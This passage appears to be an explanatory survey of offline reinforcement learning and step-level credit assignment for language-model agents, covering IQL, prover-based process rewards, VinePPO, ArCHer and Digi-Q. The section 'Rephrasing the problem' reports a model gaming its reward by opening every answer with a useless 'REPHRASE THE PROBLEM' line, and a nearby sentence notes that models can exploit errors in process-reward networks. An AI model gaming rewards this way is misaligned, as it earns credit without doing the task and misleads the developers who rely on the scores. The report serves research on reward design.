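Raising τ makes the estimate depend on fewer of the recorded actions, so a higher τ is not always better. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.9 for AntMaze and 0.7 for locomotion. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that setting τ too high reduced IQL's total return by 16.2%.

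Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe the same trade-off. Their 15 × 15 grid has one good cell and many bad ones with noisy rewards. When the behaviour policy mixed 80% random moves with 20% optimal ones, one round of improvement did best. When they replaced the optimal moves with the worst possible ones, several rounds did much better than one. The agent now had more data about the noisy cells, so its errors were smaller. The behaviour policy also reached the good cell so rarely that Q^μ contained little information about how to get there. Repeated improvement spreads both information and errors, so it is better when the data cover the alternatives well and the recorded behaviour is poor. Even so, adding a small share of data from a partly trained policy to a random dataset put the one-step algorithm ahead on one of the robots.

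More recent work also separates the number of policy improvements from the future behaviour assumed in the backup. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, train a chain of policies, each of which may move a little away from the one before. The first has to stay near the data, and only its actions enter the backup. The agent acts with the last policy, so the learned values are those of a more cautious policy than the one it follows.

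On nine D4RL locomotion tasks, chains of four policies averaged 79.9 over a range of fairly large total steps, while a single policy averaged 41.9. With smaller total steps, the averages were 69.1 and 66.6. In the larger range, the last policy in the chain scored about 9 points above the first, so the later improvements helped. Splitting the step also keeps the first policy closer to the data, which changes the learned values, and this probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. Starting each policy from the one before it does not seem essential, since chains in which every later step was measured from the first policy did about as well on average.

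### Long tasks and large datasets

These D4RL scores are now mainly of historical interest. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes D4RL as saturated since 2024 and uses a harder benchmark, OGBench.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether enough data would let existing offline methods solve OGBench's hardest tasks, such as rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion transitions per task, about a thousand times the usual amount, and removed goals that might require actions or states unlike those in the data. None of the four standard methods tested, including IQL, solved all four tasks, and none made any progress with the eight cubes. Enlarging the networks to as many as 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, did not fix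 this.

Missing actions are an unlikely explanation, because the same methods solved versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts. Park and colleagues blame the number of backups between the goal and the start. Even with good coverage, each backup adds a small error to the error already in its target. If every backup added 0.01 in the same direction, without discounting, a task of 4,096 steps would accumulate an error of about 41. With 64-step returns, the same task would need only 64 backups and accumulate an error of 0.64.

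One experiment used a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered the lock evenly, so extrapolation had little effect. As the lock got longer, DQN's performance fell faster with one-step targets than with 64-step targets. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step values were much further from Q*, and their error grew with distance from the goal.

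Multi-step returns include the rewards from recorded actions, so they work well only if those actions are nearly optimal over short stretches, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

The paper's own method, SHARSA, applies one-step improvement to subgoals. One network proposes states that the behaviour policy might reach n steps later, and the agent picks the one with the highest value under SARSA. Another network imitates the actions that led to such states. SHARSA and a variant that also selects among low-level actions were the only methods to make substantial progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered them all. Replacing SARSA with IQL at τ = 0.7 or 0.9 did not improve the results. This differs from the AntMaze results, possibly because a billion transitions make small differences in Q^μ easier to detect.

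*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares newer methods on the giant humanoid maze, again with a billion transitions.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| IQL | 3% |
| One-step backups | 3% |
| SHARSA | 42% |
| Multi-step returns | 78% |
| Complete recorded returns | 79% |
| Transitive RL | 79% |
| DCRL, the paper's own method | 93% |

Using complete recorded returns means assuming that the agent will follow the behaviour policy all the way to the goal. IQL assumes something closer to the best behaviour the dataset supports, yet complete returns did far better. In this maze, avoiding thousands of backups mattered more than assuming good behaviour. The result comes from a single environment, and the ranking may differ where the recorded behaviour is less useful.

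Transitive RL tries to keep both advantages by joining pieces of recorded routes. *Transitive RL* (2025) relies on the fact that the shortest route from s to a goal g is never longer than a route through some intermediate state w. If reaching a goal in d steps is worth γ^d, this means

V*(s, g) ≥ V*(s, w) V*(w, g).

Suppose one recording shows how to get from s to w in 30 steps and another shows how to get from w to g in 40. The agent can then assign reaching g from s a value of at least γ^70, even if no recording covers the whole route. In the best case, with ideal intermediate states in a deterministic environment, each round can double the length of the known routes, so 12 rounds could cover 4,096 steps.

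Searching for the best intermediate state reintroduces a maximum over estimates, which can favour a connection whose length is underestimated. *GTRL* (2026) combines the joining rule with one-step backups, which tie the estimates to recorded transitions.

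## Whose continuation scores a language model's steps

Developers who train language models to solve problems in several steps also have to choose which later behaviour to assume. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a maths problem, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next step of the solution, such as a line of working. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, usually without discounting.

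This outcome reward does not show which steps helped, so a process reward also scores each step. One common method has some policy μ complete the solution several times after that step and counts the correct answers. The result estimates Q^μ, the value of the step if μ writes the rest. The policy μ can be the model in training or a separate "prover" model. In theory it could also be an ideal solver, which would make the score Q*.

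### A prover that succeeds from everywhere

Suppose a model has written two partial solutions to the same problem, A and B. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Who completes the solution | Success from A | Success from B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Strong prover | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| Ideal solver | 100% | 100% | none |

Steps A and B get very different scores when the model continues from them, but nearly the same score when the prover does. They get exactly the same score when the ideal solver continues, because it can abandon bad work and start again as long as it has room to write. For the same reason, a step that only restates the question gets full marks under the ideal solver. Without discounting, such a step is like waiting in the wait-or-go task, where the action gap was zero.

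A small difference also takes more completions to measure. The program needs about 10 completions of each partial solution if the model writes them, or about 1,200 if the prover does, for the gap between A and B to be twice its standard error.

The prover at least ranks A above B. But suppose a third partial solution, C, sets up a difficult method. The prover succeeds from C 99.5% of the time, and the model 5%. A program that kept the partial solution with the highest prover score would keep C, and the model would solve the problem 5% of the time instead of 60%. The agent in the hallway task made the same mistake when it entered the room that was best for an agent with better control.

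### Which provers help

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, analysed the choice of prover and tested it. They reward a step for progress, meaning the change it makes to the prover's chance of success:

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s).

The full reward for a step is Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a), where π is the model in training, μ is the prover, and α sets the prover's weight. A prover that rates all steps alike adds nothing, but it does little harm because the reward still includes the model's own chance of success. Using the model as its own prover adds no information, because the standard policy-gradient update already credits each step with its advantage under π. The extra term only makes the same update larger.

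Setlur and colleagues prove that one small update improves the model by at least an amount proportional to

E[ Var_π(A^μ) ] + E[ A^μ A^π ].

The variance is large if the prover's scores differ widely between the steps the model might write. The other term is negative if steps that score well under the prover tend to score badly under the model. A useful prover therefore has to give the model's possible steps different scores without conflicting too much with the model's own, but it need not be stronger than the model. The proof assumes exact values and a separately stored probability for each step. The bound is also loose, since it is zero for a prover whose scores never vary, even though the model would still learn from the outcome reward.

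Best-of-K provers are a convenient family to study. Such a prover lets the model write K completions and succeeds if any of them is correct, so

Q^μ = 1 − (1 − Q^π)^K.

This formula increases with Q^π, so a Best-of-K prover never reverses the model's own ranking, though it changes the size of the differences. The table shows the gap between two partial solutions, again with invented success rates.

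| K | Model succeeds 60% and 20% of the time | Model succeeds 10% and 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 8 points |
| 2 | 48 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 38 points | 27 points |
| 32 | 0.1 points | 49 points |

A strong prover distinguishes well between steps on problems that are hard for the model, but barely does so on easier ones. The best prover therefore depends on the model and may change as the model improves.

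Setlur and colleagues tested this with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 models on MATH, a set of competition problems. They used beam search, which repeatedly extends several partial solutions and keeps those with the highest scores. For the model with 2 billion parameters, a Best-of-4 prover did better than Best-of-2 or Best-of-32 at every search size. They also used the three models as provers for one another. The best prover for the 2-billion model was the 9-billion model, and the best for the 9-billion model was the 27-billion model. For the 27-billion model, the weaker 9-billion model was a better prover than the 27-billion model itself.

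With a Best-of-4 prover, beam search was over 8% more accurate than using a network trained to predict correctness to pick from complete answers. The saving in computation is given as 1.5 to 5 times in the paper's abstract, but as 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest in its results section. Beam search on Q^π alone is a better baseline for measuring the prover's contribution, and adding the prover made that search about eight times as efficient.

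Setlur and colleagues then used the combined reward to train the two smaller models. The trained models were over 7% more accurate than models trained on outcomes alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the data. Earlier process rewards had improved training by only 1–2%. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both, although the models in training overtook it within a few updates. The researchers expect updating the prover during training to help further, but did not test this.

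A toy task shows both limits on the prover's strength. The model had to write a sequence containing five hidden numbers in order, and one setting controlled how strongly the prover favoured the correct next number. The model's own starting strength was equivalent to a setting of 5. Provers helped only at settings between about 8 and 15. Weaker provers rarely finished the sequence even from a good start, and stronger ones finished it from almost any start.

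These experiments support the claim that an overly strong prover adds little, but they do not show how often a prover reverses the model's ranking, as it does in the example of C. The language-model results also come from one family of models and one set of problems.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses the combined reward from *Rewarding Progress* as a baseline for a new one. A process reward usually comes from a trained network, so its scores can be biased, and the language model can learn to exploit errors in them. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore aims to use process rewards without losing the reliability of a checked final answer.

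### Rephrasing the problem

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success itself, using Q^π + αQ^μ. The model learned to begin every answer with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A prover that can solve the problem before this line can usually solve it afterwards, so Q^μ is high even though the model has made no progress. In one example, the model rephrased a question about choosing 4 committee members from 25, wrote down the right formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

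This behaviour resembles that of an agent that delays because its values are calculated as if a better agent will finish the task. But the comparison kept the same prover and changed the form of the reward. With exact scores for every possible step, both forms would lead to the same update, because V^μ(s) is the same for all steps in a state. In practice the program scores only the steps it has sampled, and subtracting V^μ(s) makes the updates less noisy. Setlur and colleagues found that training on Q^μ repeatedly got stuck on the useless first step, although better solutions would have earned more reward.

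How much the prover matters also depends on how a program adds up process rewards. Suppose the prover's chance of success starts at 50%, rises to 90% after one step and falls to 30% after the next, and the final answer is wrong. The changes are +40, −60 and −30 points. They add up to −50, which depends only on the starting chance and the result. If each step's credit included all later changes, the intermediate chances would cancel in the same way, leaving only the result and the prover's chance of success before the step. That chance is the same whatever the model writes next, so the prover could reduce noise but not change which steps the model prefers on average. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step only with its own change.

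*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) instead credits each step with a return that includes the final outcome reward. If that return also summed the process rewards, and these were changes in a prover's chance of success, they would cancel in this way.

### Completions by the model itself

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) scores the steps of a solution using completions by the model being trained. At each step, the current model writes nine completions, and their rewards are averaged. The change in this average from one step to the next is the step's advantage. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, so it relies on sampled outcomes rather than on another estimated value. It assumes that the model will continue as it does now.

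The method is practical because a program can return to any earlier point in a text by giving the model the words up to that point again. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) adds that this may not restore the model's internal state exactly, and that the estimated chance of success is unbiased only for the way the program generates completions. If the deployed model has a stricter length limit, for example, its chance of success may be lower than the estimate.

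Group-relative methods such as GRPO don't need the extra completions. They sample several complete answers to a question, compare each answer's reward with the group's average, and give every token in an answer the same credit. These methods also rely on the model's own continuation, but a good early step loses credit if the rest of the answer goes wrong. With the invented numbers above, the step that leads to A would lose credit this way in 40% of answers. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) treats the outcome reward as the simplest process reward, with the whole answer as a single step.

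Setlur and colleagues argue that scoring steps with the model's own advantages leads to the same average update as rewarding outcomes. Even so, in tests of two models on two sets of maths problems, Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO reached higher accuracy than GRPO and PPO, an older method that trains a value network to predict the model's success. Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on the smaller model and two thirds on the larger. Less noisy credit can explain this gain without any change in the assumed continuation. Setlur and colleagues argue that a well-chosen prover would help more, but their evidence for this is the theorem and the toy task.

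Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked the values against 256 completions per step. For most of training, PPO's value network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the measured value rose gradually to 65%, compared with 70–90% for VinePPO throughout. The network was trained to predict the right quantity, the success of the model being trained, so this was an estimation error that assuming a different continuation would not have fixed.

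### Critics for agents that act in the world

An agent that shops online or operates a phone cannot always return to an earlier state, because it may already have bought the item or sent the message. Developers can instead train a critic on recorded experience.

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains a critic for agents that hold conversations or use websites. The critic scores whole utterances, such as a question or a search command, and a separate update adjusts the tokens within each utterance. The critic has two estimates: Q(s, a), which moves towards r + γV(s′), and V(s), which moves towards the average Q-value of utterances that the current model writes in state s. The backup therefore assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it does now, much like Expected SARSA. It also avoids searching for the best possible utterance, since there are far too many to check.

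CHAI, an earlier method by Verma and colleagues (2022), uses the maximum value over several utterances from a frozen language model in its backup. This is more optimistic than ArCHer's average, but it is reasonable if the agent will choose the same way later. CHAI's agent does act by choosing the highest-scoring candidate, from five in Zhou and colleagues' tests. CHAI improved faster than ArCHer at first but often ended up worse, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the frozen model limited its choices.

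*Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same backup for an agent that controls an Android phone from screenshots. The critic learns from a fixed dataset and again averages over the actions of the agent's policy. For each recorded screen, the program then samples 16 actions from a policy that imitates the data, and trains the agent to imitate the highest-scoring one if that action's value is above average for the screen.

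The critic is trained before the agent improves, so its values are based on the older behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the imitating policy taps the right button on some later screen 25% of the time. If the critic ranked 16 samples correctly, the best one would be right 99% of the time. An agent that learned to match those choices would do much better than the 25% reflected in the critic's values. The agent might therefore avoid a route it can now complete, as with the one-step methods of the previous section.

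| Method | Continuation assumed in the score | How the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | the current model's | as the current model |
| ArCHer, learning online | the current model's | as the current model |
| CHAI | the best of several candidates | picks the best of several candidates |
| Digi-Q | the policy's before improvement | as the improved policy |

Some newer methods define the continuation less clearly. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), a language model reads the response to the agent's latest action, describes one possible future, and uses it to judge whether the action was optimal. In *PRO-CUA* (2026), a judging model decides whether a proposed action on a computer would advance the task, without executing the action. If the imagined future or the judgement assumes a more capable agent, the score has the same weakness as one based on a strong prover. One could check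 this by having the agent try to finish the task from the same state many times and comparing its success rate with the score.

### Learning from slightly older models

Training often reuses a batch of answers for several updates, so after the first update the model differs from the one that wrote them. PPO and GRPO correct for this with importance sampling on each token. But *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* keeps each step's advantage fixed during these updates, so the step's credit still reflects how the older model continued.

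Suppose the older model completed A 20% of the time and B 30%, and the current one completes A 60% of the time and B 30%. The stored credit still favours B, and the correction for the current token does not change that. The program has to generate new answers before the credit can favour A. *PRO-CUA* reduces the problem by reusing only the recorded states, where the current model proposes new actions and the judge scores them.

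ArCHer can use much older data because it recomputes V(s) with utterances from the current model. Zhou and colleagues varied the amount of stored experience in a game where the agent guesses a city. Learning was unstable when the program kept only the latest 48 games. Larger stores made it more stable, but beyond a certain size they made no further difference. In another guessing game, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach an average score that took PPO more than 100,000.

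Digi-Q collects no new data. On the web-shopping test, it succeeded in 58.0% of tasks, while DigiRL, an earlier method, succeeded in 47.6% with recorded data and 57.3% with fresh interaction. On general phone tasks, Digi-Q scored 71.2%, while DigiRL scored 59.0% with recorded data and 74.5% with interaction. Each test used 96 instructions, so the differences between Digi-Q and the interactive version of DigiRL may be due to chance.

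### Testing whether the backup causes a stall

When a language-model agent repeats the same search or gives up, that alone is not evidence that its training assumed better future behaviour. The agent may be imitating people who often repeated searches. Noise may make its critic overestimate the value of searching, or a length penalty may make quitting worthwhile. Giving up can also be the right choice if the agent would probably fail anyway.

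Testing the explanation requires two agents that start from the same model and learn from the same recorded data with the same policy update. They should differ only in how their critics value the next state. One critic would average over the agent's own actions, and the other would use the best candidate action or give extra weight to the better ones. The dataset should be fixed because agents that collect their own data would soon learn from different experience. The experimenters would then count loops and early exits over several training runs.

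If the assumed continuation is the cause, the agent with the optimistic critic should stall more often. To rule out overestimation, the experimenters could start from states where the agent stalls and let a stronger policy finish, for example one that picks the best of several candidates at each step. If that policy achieves the value the critic predicted but the agent does not, the estimate is accurate only for the assumed behaviour. If neither achieves it, the critic has overestimated.

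*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) compares the two kinds of backup in agents that are not language models. In its preliminary experiments, the optimal backup sped up learning but could cause overestimation, so the method gradually shifts from that backup towards the one based on the agent's own policy.

Bai and colleagues kept the agent and data fixed and changed how the critic learned. Digi-Q succeeded in 58.0% of web-shopping tasks when the critic learned from backups, and in 37.5% when it learned from complete recorded returns. They attribute the difference to noise in the returns. If the agent starts out behaving much like the policy that collected the data, both critics assume nearly the same continuation, so this comparison doesn't test the assumption either.

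Zhou and colleagues compared critics in a small offline study of Twenty Questions, where the agent must guess a hidden word and loses one point for each question that does not end the game. One critic used implicit Q-learning, which favours the better recorded actions. Another used SARSA on the recorded next utterance. The rest of the training was the same.

| Critic | How the agent learned from it | Average return |
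|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | weighted imitation | −14.1 |
| SARSA | weighted imitation | −14.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning | policy gradient plus imitation | −15.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | policy gradient | −20 |
| None | imitation of the best games | −15.4 |
| None | imitation of all games | −16.8 |

The more optimistic critic did better by less than half a question per game. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for maximising over actions, but they call the study preliminary and report no error ranges for these scores. They measured only the return, not how often the agent repeated itself or asked useless questions. Every extra question lowers the score, so the game already discourages the kind of delay that an undiscounted task allows.

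The agent that scored −20 used up all its questions in almost every game without finding the word. Zhou and colleagues attribute this collapse to the policy update, which did nothing to keep the agent close to the recorded utterances. The agent might look as if it keeps postponing its guess, but it used the same kind of critic as the agent that scored −14.1.
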